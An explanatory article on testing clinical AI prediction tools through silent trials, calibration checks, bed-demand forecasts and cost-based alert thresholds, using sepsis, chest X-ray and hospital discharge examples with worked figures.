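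Running the tool silently does make its accuracy easier to measure. Once alerts are live, a correct one may prompt treatment that prevents the outcome, so it looks like a false alert in the record. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a model retrained on such records can underestimate the risk of the patients it helped.

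### Setting up the trial

The hospital first freezes the model version, the threshold, any muting rule and, for a language model, the prompt. If the vendor updates the model during the silent run, the results combine data from two different tools, and the hospital should start counting again.

The scores should go to a separate database and stay out of the patient's record. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a condition of ethics approval at the testing stage. Under its framework, if the output influences care, the study becomes a clinical intervention and needs stricter review. Leaks are easy to overlook. For example, someone might forget to remove a risk column from the ward's patient list.

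The database should hold every score, with the time, the patient's identifier and the inputs the model used. At Stanford, a separate program later adds the outcome. The hospital should also log every failed run, because otherwise an outage will look like a night with few patients.

Clinicians who did not build the tool then judge a sample of cases. They should not see the tool's scores, which could sway them. The protocol for *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, a study of an eye-disease tool, follows this rule. Two reviewers per case are better than one. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two senior radiologists worked independently and an outside colleague arbitrated.

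A random sample of 100 encounters would contain only about three septic patients. Oversampling encounters near the cut-off is more useful, because a small change in the score or the threshold there decides whether staff get an alert, but the hospital then has to correct for it. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly encounters have a highest score within five points of the cut-off. Reviewers read 200 of these and find 20 cases of sepsis, then read 90 of the other 9,000 and find 2. The raw rate is 22 in 290, or 7.6%. But each reviewed record near the cut-off represents 5 encounters and each of the others represents 100, so the estimate is 20 × 5 + 2 × 100 = 300 cases, or 3% of all encounters.

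One more case among the 90 would have raised that estimate to 400. The sample is good for checking the computer's labels and understanding errors near the cut-off, but the hospital needs the full log to estimate sensitivity.

### How long the trial must run

The length of the silent run depends mainly on the number of true cases. If the tool catches a share *p* of *n* septic patients, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. The table applies this formula to a tool that catches 60% of septic patients, in a setting where 3% of encounters involve sepsis. The last column gives the chance that a tool with a true sensitivity of 60% would meet the pass criterion from the test on old records, which requires the whole interval to lie above 50%.

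| Septic patients | Encounters needed | 95% interval for sensitivity | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 42% to 78% | 18% |
| 100 | about 3,300 | 50% to 70% | 54% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 54% to 66% | 94% |

With 30 cases, the hospital would reject this tool about four times out of five, even though it is good enough. With 100 cases, the hospital would reject it about half the time. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

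The hospital in setting A sees 300 septic patients in a month. A hospital with 1,000 encounters a month would need ten months to see as many, and might do better to pool its results with similar hospitals that run the same version of the tool. A large hospital would reach 30 cases in three days, possibly without a weekend, so it should also set a minimum silent period of several full weeks.

Managers should fix the number of cases in advance. If they check the results every week and launch the first time the confidence interval lies entirely above 50%, a tool that catches only half of septic patients gets many chances to pass by luck.

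### Launch, adjust or stop

The criteria for launch should cover the workload and the software as well as accuracy. Those for the hypothetical hospital might look like this:

| Measure | Launch if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before clinicians act | The whole 95% interval is above 50% | Stop, unless the hospital finds a cause it can fix |
| Flagged encounters | No more than 1,200 a month, and no more than 4 an hour in the emergency department | Change the threshold or muting rule and retest |
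| Scores on time | At least 99% arrive within 15 minutes of the scheduled time | Repair the data feed and retest |

The retest needs new patients, because an adjustment that fits the first group may fit them partly by chance. After fixing the image format, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model with data from the first silent trial and ran a second one on new patients. The AUROC was 0.91, and the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys, above the clinicians' target of 90%. It also flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, so a hospital would still have to decide whether it could handle that many false alerts.

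Abandoning a tool after its silent trial should be a normal result. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked on the Toronto trial, calls the silent trial there "the 'algorithm graveyard'".

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

English radiologists have a backlog of chest X-rays requested by GPs, about 1% of which show a detectable lung cancer. Seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester wanted software to move the suspicious X-rays up the queue. The product they chose, made by Annalise.ai, detects up to 124 kinds of abnormality, and each site must decide which of them should make an X-ray urgent. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used a silent trial to make that choice.

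The software ran in the background on 13,802 X-rays over two months in 2024. The run showed how many X-rays each setting would prioritise, but two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer. The researchers therefore measured sensitivity on the X-rays of 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer, and assumed that 1% of the new patients, or 138, had the disease.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Sensitivity | Share of X-rays prioritised | Estimated cancers missed, of 138 |
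|---|---|---|---|
| 18 most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 13 |
| 32 chosen after clinical review | 95.9% | 21.6% | 6 |
| All 41 of possible concern | 97.3% | 37.9% | 4 |

The trusts' clinicians chose the middle setting. Compared with the strictest one, it would catch about 7 more cancers in two months and prioritise about 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, or roughly 210 for each extra cancer. Moving from the middle setting to the widest would prioritise over 1,100 more X-rays without cancer for each extra cancer caught. The results also went into the formal safety case that the NHS requires before launch.

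The trial gives a good estimate of the workload and a weaker one of the benefit. The 1,282 past X-rays included only cancers where the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so the 95.9% figure doesn't cover the ones radiologists overlook. Bramley and colleagues also chose the 32 abnormalities using the same X-rays on which they then measured performance, and they acknowledge that this is calibration, not independent validation. They did not measure how much longer the other 78% of patients would wait. Annalise.ai staff co-wrote the paper.

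### What published silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) searched three databases for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and PPV. Far fewer checked the tool's output against patients' true clinical status in that setting, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The trials also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the tool or what patients and clinicians thought of it.

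A silent trial that reports only an AUROC loses much of its value, because it may show that performance has dropped but not whether the cause is the patients, the data feed or the labels. Published results may also be better than is typical, since a hospital that drops a tool at this stage has little reason to write a paper about it.

No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international group that is developing some, and wants silent trials to become mandatory. The group's paper, *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), argues that hospitals should also use silent trials to choose thresholds, test how the tool fits into daily work, check fairness and involve patients. The Toronto team did some of this by surveying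 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

### When the hidden score flags a patient in danger

Suppose a tool running silently gives a patient a score far above the cut-off at 03:00. The staff have noticed nothing unusual, and by morning she is in septic shock. If someone had passed on the alert, she might have had antibiotics hours earlier.

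The best defence of withholding the alert is that nobody could have known it was the important one. Most flagged patients do not have sepsis, and clinicians already suspect it in many of those who do, as the Michigan test of the Epic model showed. A duty to pass on the important alert would in practice require passing on every alert, which would mean launching the tool before testing it. The patient's care was also no worse than it would have been without the trial.

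This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. Chislett and colleagues discuss the related practice of withholding a working model's scores from doctors for some patients, so that researchers can retrain the model on data it has not influenced. They argue that doctors should consider a score if it is available and accurate enough, and that withholding it may be wrong when patients could come to harm, even if they consent. At the start of a silent trial, nobody knows whether the tool is accurate enough at that hospital. After 300 cases the hospital may well know, so it should decide promptly and not leave a tool that has passed running silently for months.

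Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem when a scan taken for research shows a possible tumour. Some ethicists appeal to a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to prevent serious harm when doing so takes little sacrifice. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (2026) disputes this argument because ruling out false positives takes resources, those that remain burden healthy people, and even a correct finding may not help the patient.

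For chest X-rays, though, rescuing patients whose findings were missed can be fairly easy. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the software disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 radiology reports. One radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. A tumour missed a month ago is still worth reporting, but a sepsis alert may be useless by the next morning. Rescuing patients with sepsis would therefore take a clinician on call day and night, which is much like running the tool live.

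Silent trials have no guidelines of their own, so researchers have to borrow rules from other research. The protocol for a health-education trial in heart patients, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, allows only the lead investigator or designated staff to break the blinding, and only in a medical emergency and with a written record. *A Just Standard*, which concerns brain imaging, says that data scientists lack the expertise to judge a scan and that researchers would decide borderline cases differently, which is a reason not to leave the decision to whoever sees the result.

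A hospital could combine these ideas. Nobody would watch the scores live, but if a reviewer found a patient who still needed treatment, a named clinician would check the record and call the treating team. The hospital would log each call and report the trial's results with and without the patients who prompted calls. An ethics committee should approve this rule before the trial starts because, under the framework of Eto and colleagues, even one such call lets the tool's output influence care.

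The Greater Manchester team avoided the question by anonymising its data before analysis, which protected privacy and kept the trial simple. But Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent false positives may have been undiagnosed cancers, and the analysts could not alert those patients' doctors because the data was anonymised.

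## Checking calibration and forecasting beds from individual risks

A tool can pass a silent trial on sensitivity and workload and still give the wrong probabilities. This has little effect if the tool only flags the riskiest patients, because the hospital can choose a cut-off that works on its own records. But it is a serious problem when someone uses the scores as probabilities, as a bed planner does when adding up the risks of everyone in the emergency department.

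### Calibration and ranking

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* formally defines calibration. A model is calibrated at a risk *r* if P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *r*) = *r*, where *S* is the predicted risk and *Y* is 1 for patients who have the outcome. The model is calibrated if this holds at every risk.

The AUROC does not test calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*, are doubled for every patient. A 20% risk becomes 33%, because its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5. A 3% risk becomes 5.8% and an 80% risk becomes 89%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is unchanged, but all the probabilities are now wrong.

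Errors like this can change who gets treated. In *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on two million UK patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110. A health service that chose by AUROC alone would therefore pick NICE Framingham and select almost twice as many men for treatment.

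### From totals to a curve

The weakest check divides the observed number of cases by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted risks. If the predicted risks for the 10,000 monthly encounters in setting A add up to 600 and 300 patients develop sepsis, the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, so the tool predicts twice as many cases as occur. If reviewers oversampled records near the cut-off, the hospital has to weight the records before calculating the totals, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains for a similar type of sample.

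A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and another 1,000 a risk of 45%, when the true risks are 10% and 40%. The tool predicts 500 cases in total, and 500 occur.

The calibration intercept and slope can catch this. They come from fitting the following formula to the hospital's own patients, where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds and *p̂* is the predicted risk:

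logit(P(*Y* = 1)) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p̂*)

With perfect calibration, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. To check the overall level of risk, analysts usually fix *b* at 1 and estimate *a* alone. A negative intercept then means the tool overestimates risk. For the model that doubles everyone's odds, *a* is −ln 2, or −0.69.

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. This often happens when a complex model has learned random noise in its training data (overfitting). In the example with 2,000 patients, the slope is about 0.65, which shows the problem that the ratio did not.

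But the formula describes only a straight line on the log-odds scale. A tool that overestimates medium risks and underestimates both high and low ones can still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. A smoothed calibration curve can show this by plotting the predicted risk against the share of patients with similar predictions who had the outcome. If the tool is well calibrated, the curve stays close to the diagonal. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and lists this plot among the few essential ones.

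The calibration curve needs more data than the other checks. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, and accept the intercept and slope alone for smaller samples. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 6,700 encounters to collect 200 cases. The hospital in setting A would reach that number in three weeks, while one with 1,000 encounters a month would need almost seven months.

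A tool can have a perfect calibration curve and still give some groups the wrong risk, because the curve averages over all patients with the same predicted risk. If a tool gives a 20% risk to older patients whose true risk is 30% and to as many younger patients whose true risk is 10%, about 20% of them will have the outcome, and the curve will look correct at that point. The strictest standard, strong calibration, requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian, but a hospital can at least draw separate curves for its larger patient groups.

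### The trouble with one error figure

Analysts often reduce the curve to a single number to compare tools or patient groups. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort patients into bins by predicted risk and average the gap between predicted and observed risk across the bins. The integrated calibration index is the average gap between each prediction and the smoothed curve.

Binned measures can be misleading when the outcome is rare. With bins ten percentage points wide and a 3% outcome, nearly everyone may fall into the lowest bin. Suppose the tool predicts a 1% risk for half the patients and a 5% risk for the other half, but the true risks are the reverse. The average prediction and the observed rate in the bin are both 3%, so the measured error is zero. Narrower bins would help, but each would hold fewer cases. Large relative errors can also look small in percentage points.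 Predicting 6% when the true risk is 3% is an error of only three percentage points, but it doubles the expected number of cases.

In small samples, by contrast, calibration measures based on absolute gaps tend to overstate the error, because chance deviations in either direction count as positive (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026, *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*). For 300 patients whose predicted and true risks are both 3%, the standard error of the observed rate is about one percentage point. The average apparent error is therefore about 0.8 points, even though the tool is perfectly calibrated. With 30,000 patients, the average would be about 0.08 points.

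A tool can therefore look worse calibrated for a small ethnic group than for a large one even when it is equally well calibrated for both. Of the several corrections Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose, shrinking the whole error curve by a single factor removed the most bias in their simulations, but it could slightly increase the typical error when there was little bias to remove.

### Looking near the threshold

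Where a model's errors occur can matter more than their average size. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* examines a model that estimates cancer risk in people with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, which covered some 92% of patients. Above that it overestimated risk, so a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed rate of around 20%.

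For a clinic that investigates everyone above 10%, this error changes nothing, since these patients are over the threshold anyway. A clinic with a threshold of 25% would investigate patients whose true risk is below it. The hospital should therefore check the calibration curve most closely around its threshold, especially if it set the threshold by weighing missed cases against unnecessary investigations, because that method requires accurate risks. A bed forecast has no threshold, so errors anywhere in the range affect the total.

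### Repairing the probabilities

A hospital that finds poor calibration has four main repairs to choose from.

| Repair | What it does | Local data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | Adds one constant to every patient's log-odds | Least | Cannot correct predictions that are too extreme |
| Logistic recalibration | Applies the fitted *a* and *b* to every prediction | Somewhat more | Cannot correct a curve that bends |
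| Isotonic regression | Replaces predictions with a step function that never falls as the original risk rises | Much more | Follows random noise in small samples |
| Refitting | Estimates the model's coefficients again | Enough to build a model | Can overfit, and buyers may lack access to the model |

An intercept update that subtracts 0.69 from each patient's log-odds would fully repair the model that doubles everyone's odds. The first two repairs leave the ranking of patients unchanged as long as *b* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, and refitting can change the order.

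Repairing calibration with too little data can easily make it worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested the first three repairs on simulated patients whose true risks were known. For models developed on 500 patients, every repair based on 100 local patients made calibration worse. In one scenario where 10% of patients had the outcome, logistic recalibration raised the average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 local patients, the intercept update and logistic recalibration did not harm these models, but helped a lot only where the original model was poor. Isotonic regression did worst with both 100 and 500 local patients.

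Logistic recalibration on 500 patients usually made models developed on 3,000 patients slightly worse. Recalibration is easier to justify for a tool developed elsewhere. Ebrahim also used real clinical data and found that no model stayed calibrated when the outcome was more or less common in the new population, but that recalibration on 500 local patients largely corrected this. A sepsis tool would probably need a much larger sample, because if only 3% of patients have the outcome, 500 patients include about 15 cases.

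Refitting a model makes sense when miscalibration is serious and data are plentiful. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so it overestimated risk and its predictions were too extreme. Refitting it on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration curve.

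A hospital can also recalibrate the model separately for each patient group. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits *a* and *b* within each diagnosis group. This can correct errors that cancel out when the groups are pooled, but it leaves less data for each fit. Any recalibration needs testing on patients whose data were not used to fit it. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) split their test data by date, fitted isotonic regression on the earlier half and checked calibration on the later half.

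### Turning a vendor's score into a probability

Scores like the Epic Sepsis Model's run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so dividing them by 100 and adding them up would give a meaningless forecast. To convert them to probabilities, the hospital first chooses an outcome and time window, such as sepsis within 12 hours of the 16:00 score. It then fits a logistic regression of past outcomes on past scores (or an isotonic regression if it has enough cases) and draws a calibration curve for later patients. It has to repeat this work whenever the vendor changes the model. The probabilities apply only to the chosen outcome and time window, so a probability of sepsis cannot be used as a probability of admission.

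### Working out a bed forecast

Suppose twenty patients are waiting in an emergency department. Ten have an 80% chance of admission and ten have a 30% chance. The expected number of admissions is the sum of the risks, 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 = 11.

The planner also needs to know how far the actual number may differ from 11. If the admissions are independent, the variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all patients, which is 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.21 = 3.7, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 1.9 beds. Under a normal approximation, covering demand nine times in ten takes 11 + 1.28 × 1.9, or about 13.5 beds, so a planner would prepare 14. The exact calculation gives slightly fewer beds, since 13 are enough 91% of the time and 14 are enough 97%.

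If the tool has doubled the true odds, patients given 80% really have a 67% chance of admission, and those given 30% have about 18%. Expected demand is then 8.4 beds, and 11 beds would cover demand more than nine times in ten, so a planner who prepares 13 keeps two beds out of use unnecessarily. If the tool has instead halved the true odds, expected demand is 13.5 beds, and 13 will be too few about half the time.

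The independence assumption can also fail. In a flu outbreak, many waiting patients may have the same illness, and if it is more severe than usual, their chances of admission rise together. As a simple model, suppose every patient's true odds of admission are twice the predicted odds on half of all evenings and half the predicted odds on the rest. Average demand is still about 11 beds, but the standard deviation rises from 1.9 to 3.2.

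| What is really happening | Expected admissions | Chance that 13 beds are enough | Beds needed to cover demand nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks correct and independent | 11.0 | 91% | 13 |
| Tool doubles the true odds | 8.4 | Over 99% | 11 |
| Tool halves the true odds | 13.5 | 49% | 16 |
| All patients' odds rise and fall together | 11.0 | 74% | 15 |

The calibration curve would barely show the problem in the last row, because over many evenings 78% of the patients given an 80% risk and 32% of those given a 30% risk would need admission. The hospital also has to check the totals by counting how often real demand stays within the forecast range. King and colleagues did this at University College London Hospitals. Their forecasts of how many current patients would eventually need admission matched the observed totals very well. The forecasts for the next eight hours were slightly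 too low, because patients moved to the wards faster than the model predicted.

A patient with an 80% chance of admission may not need a bed this evening, so King and colleagues combined each patient's risk with the chance that admission would happen within the window. When Covid disrupted these timings, they began estimating them from only the previous six weeks. In *Estimation of patient flow in hospitals using up-to-date data*, Garcia-Vicuña, López-Cheda and colleagues (2023) warn that forecasts based on historical data can become biased in new situations, and they use only near-real-time data for pandemic waves.

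A forecast of total bed demand is useful only if most patients can use most of the beds. The early-request system that Cheng and colleagues simulated largely assumes this. In the hospital group they worked with, general medicine took 70% of patients admitted from the emergency department at one large hospital but only 16% at an academic hospital with many specialist wards. The academic hospital would need separate forecasts for different kinds of beds, each with a proportionally wider margin.

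### How accurate the forecasts are

A model that ranks patients poorly can still predict total discharges well. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used past records from four Oxfordshire hospitals to predict which patients would leave within 24 hours. For emergency patients, the main model had an AUROC of 0.86, and a basic one that used only age, sex, day of the week and time since admission had 0.71. Yet summing each model's probabilities gave daily totals with average errors of 4.9% and 5.8% respectively, or 7.2 and 8.6 discharges out of 146. The main model's error rose to 10.0% on data from after the first year of Covid. A planner who only wants the total may therefore gain more from up-to-date calibration than from a more sophisticated model.

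Discharges are harder to forecast at small hospitals, because chance has a proportionally larger effect on small totals. In *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (2025), Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues predicted afternoon discharges at two US hospitals. Forecasts made at noon had an average error of 11% at the 505-bed hospital and 24% at the 56-bed one. For forecasts made at 8 a.m., the errors were 16% and 35%. The researchers forecast the totals directly, partly because earlier research had found that summing forecasts for individual patients can give biased results.

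The choice between a model and the existing system can depend on whether the test uses old records or live data. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared a model with the electronic bookings for intensive-care beds after planned surgery at three London sites, then ran the model silently for three weeks. The table shows the root mean squared error in beds, which gives more weight to large errors.

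| Site | Model, old records | Bookings, old records | Model, live data | Bookings, live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| B | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

The bookings were better than the model at every site on old records, but on live data the model was better at the two sites that did most of the surgery. A likely reason is that staff had completed 85–95% of the booking and pre-assessment data in the old records but only 45–55% of it by the time of the live forecasts. The model's calibration was also worse on live data, especially for risks between 40% and 70%. Only 81 patients in the live test went to intensive care, so the comparison between sites is uncertain.

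### How hospitals use them

The London bed planners asked King and colleagues to time the forecasts to match their capacity reports. During the pandemic, the eight-hour forecast had an average error of 4.2 admissions, compared with 4.9 for the rolling average, a much smaller advantage than before Covid. The researchers say that the forecasts' benefits are hard to separate from those of other changes at the hospital.

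UC San Diego Health forecasts the number of boarders, patients who need admission but are still in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* (2025), by Poursoltan, Cao and colleagues, describes a model that uses hospital totals, such as recent boarding and planned surgery, rather than individual risks. Each morning, managers receive a forecast for the next four days by email. They discuss it at a daily meeting, where it can inform decisions about discharges, transfers between hospitals and the surgery schedule.

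At the La Jolla hospital, which had a median of 45.5 boarders, the model's root mean squared error one day ahead was 8.8, compared with 14.9 for the two-week average that managers had used before. At Hillcrest, with a median of 12, it was 5.1 compared with 6.2. Most of the actual numbers fell within the model's 80% intervals, which is encouraging, but a planner would want to know whether the share was close to 80%. Managers who act on a prediction of crowding may also prevent it, which could have affected the forecasts' accuracy. Poursoltan and colleagues did not measure whether boarding fell, and the procedures for acting on the forecasts were unfinished during the study.

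Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut gives its discharge predictions to ward teams, who use them in daily patient reviews. The system shows a green alert when a patient is likely to leave soon, which at first meant a 50% probability of discharge. At the largest hospital, about 70% of the alerts were correct and covered 60% of the patients who left within 48 hours. After three months, staff asked to see more potential discharges, so the hospital lowered the threshold to 25% for discharge within 24 hours and 40% for discharge within 48 hours. This reduced the share of correct alerts to 62% but raised coverage to 75%. Na and colleagues, some of whom work for the hospital network or its data consultancy, report that the average stay was 0.67 days shorter after adoption.

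Better information does not always improve patient flow. Bradford Royal Infirmary in England opened a command centre with real-time displays to help staff manage beds and patient movements. According to *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety*, related research found no improvement in measures of patient flow there. Mortality fell, but it also fell at the comparison hospital.

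## Setting the alert threshold from the costs of each error

Once a hospital has calibrated risk estimates, it can choose its alert threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. Asking for a "conservative" threshold does not settle the choice, because the word can mean a low threshold, so that the tool misses few patients, or a high one, so that staff rarely intervene. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, call a setting more conservative when its output includes more, which for an alert tool means flagging more patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the word for doctors who are reluctant to intervene.

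Which threshold is cautious depends on what staff do when a score reaches it.

| Action at or above the threshold | What the score estimates | Harm if the action is wrong | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse checks the patient | Risk of sepsis | A few minutes of the nurse's time | Low |
| Staff start antibiotics | Risk of sepsis | Side effects and resistant bacteria | Low, but higher than for a check |
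| Staff send the patient home | Chance that the patient is well enough to leave | The patient deteriorates at home | High |
| Staff refuse an intensive-care bed | Chance that the patient will die even with intensive care | A patient who could have lived dies | Very high, if any |

The last row is realistic. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive-care patients. At the chosen threshold, nearly 70% of patients in the high-risk group survived to discharge. That would be acceptable if the label only prompted an extra check, but the researchers warn against using the threshold to limit or withdraw treatment.

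The same logic applies to software that acts by itself. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls for AI agents that arrange referrals and discharges. It suggests a confidence cut-off of 0.9 as a "conservative" starting point, with higher cut-offs for irreversible actions such as changes to medication and lower ones for administrative drafts. Nobody has yet tested this design in live care.

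### From harms to a threshold

Take a patient whose risk of sepsis is *p*. If staff act, they raise a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the harm of a false alarm. If they do nothing, the expected harm is *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the harm of a miss. Acting is better when *p* × C_FN is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

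If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive.

Both terms are net harms. C_FN is the harm to a patient whom staff miss, minus the harm that the same patient would have suffered if staff had acted. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the example, the chance of death or severe illness is 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for a benign tumour that surgeons remove unnecessarily. The net harm of a miss is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, ADNEX caught 98% of cancers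 with a specificity of 61%. A threshold of 31% minimised the total number of errors but caught only 88% of cancers.

A more effective treatment lowers the threshold, because missing a patient who needs it then does more harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug prevents at least as much harm as it causes only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, that threshold would fall to 5%.

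The net harm of a missed alert is therefore only the harm that the alert could have prevented. If a doctor has already started antibiotics, as often happened in the Michigan test of the Epic model, an alert adds nothing. A hospital that counts the full harm of untreated sepsis for every miss will set its threshold too low.

To use the formula with a score like Epic's, a hospital can first convert the scores to probabilities. Alternatively, it can calculate the total harm at each cut-off in its own past records and choose the one with the lowest total. The two methods can disagree when calibration is poor. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* applies both methods to the ADNEX model's risk estimates for 894 women with ovarian tumours, counting a miss as nine times as harmful as a false positive. The formula gives a cut-off of 10%, but the total harm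 was lowest at 6%, probably because ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women.

### Comparing two settings

At setting A, the hypothetical hospital catches 60% of its septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it lowered its threshold, it might reach setting B, where it would catch 80% of septic patients and wrongly flag 25% of the others.

| Per month | Setting A | Setting B | Difference |
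|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 180 | 240 | +60 |
| Septic patients missed | 120 | 60 | −60 |
| False alarms | 970 | 2,425 | +1,455 |
| PPV | 16% | 9% | −7 points |

Setting B detects 60 more true cases but produces 1,455 more false alarms, about 24 for each extra case. It is better only if a miss is more than about 24 times as harmful as a false alarm.

If an alert leads to a two-minute check, finding one more septic patient takes about 48 minutes of extra checks on people without sepsis. A hospital with enough nurses would probably accept that. If every alert led straight to antibiotics, about 24 more people would get them unnecessarily under setting B for each extra septic patient treated, which is much harder to justify. The hospital could reasonably use setting B for checks and setting A for antibiotics.

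Net benefit turns this comparison into a single number. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives after weighting them by their relative harm:

Net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold from the cost formula. The weight *t* / (1 − *t*) equals C_FP / C_FN, so if a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, each false alarm cancels one-twentieth of a true positive. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 encounters, which is always zero when nobody is flagged.

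| Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | −14 | −245 | −1,640 | Flag nobody |
| 20 times | 132 | 119 | −185 | Setting A |
| 50 times | 161 | 192 | 106 | Setting B |
| 150 times | 174 | 224 | 235 | Flag everyone |

The best choice changes at ratios of about 5, 24 and 121. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows how to find the lowest and highest of these. A tool is better than flagging nobody if its PPV is above *t*, and better than flagging everyone if the risk among unflagged patients is below *t*. Setting A has a PPV of 15.7%, so it is worth using only if *t* is below 15.7%, or the ratio is above 5.4. In setting B, 0.8% of unflagged patients have sepsis. If that risk is enough to justify a check, the hospital should check everyone and does not need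 the tool.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold *t* for using a tool, flagging everyone and flagging nobody. The tool's cut-off moves with *t*, so the curve covers every setting. Vickers and colleagues use an invented study of men with a raised result on a prostate-cancer blood test, 10% of whom have an aggressive cancer. A model that selects men for biopsy has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for every man is slightly better. They plot the curve only up to 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

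A poorly calibrated tool can be worse than no tool. Hoessly explains that a tool that overestimates risk flags people whose true risk is below the threshold, and the PPV of the whole flagged group can fall below *t*. A tool that underestimates risk misses too many people whose true risk is above the threshold, and flagging everyone may do less harm.

### Objections to putting numbers on harm

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case of sepsis. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable data on these harms are rare and may not apply at another time or place. They also note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and think patients' views ultimately matter more.

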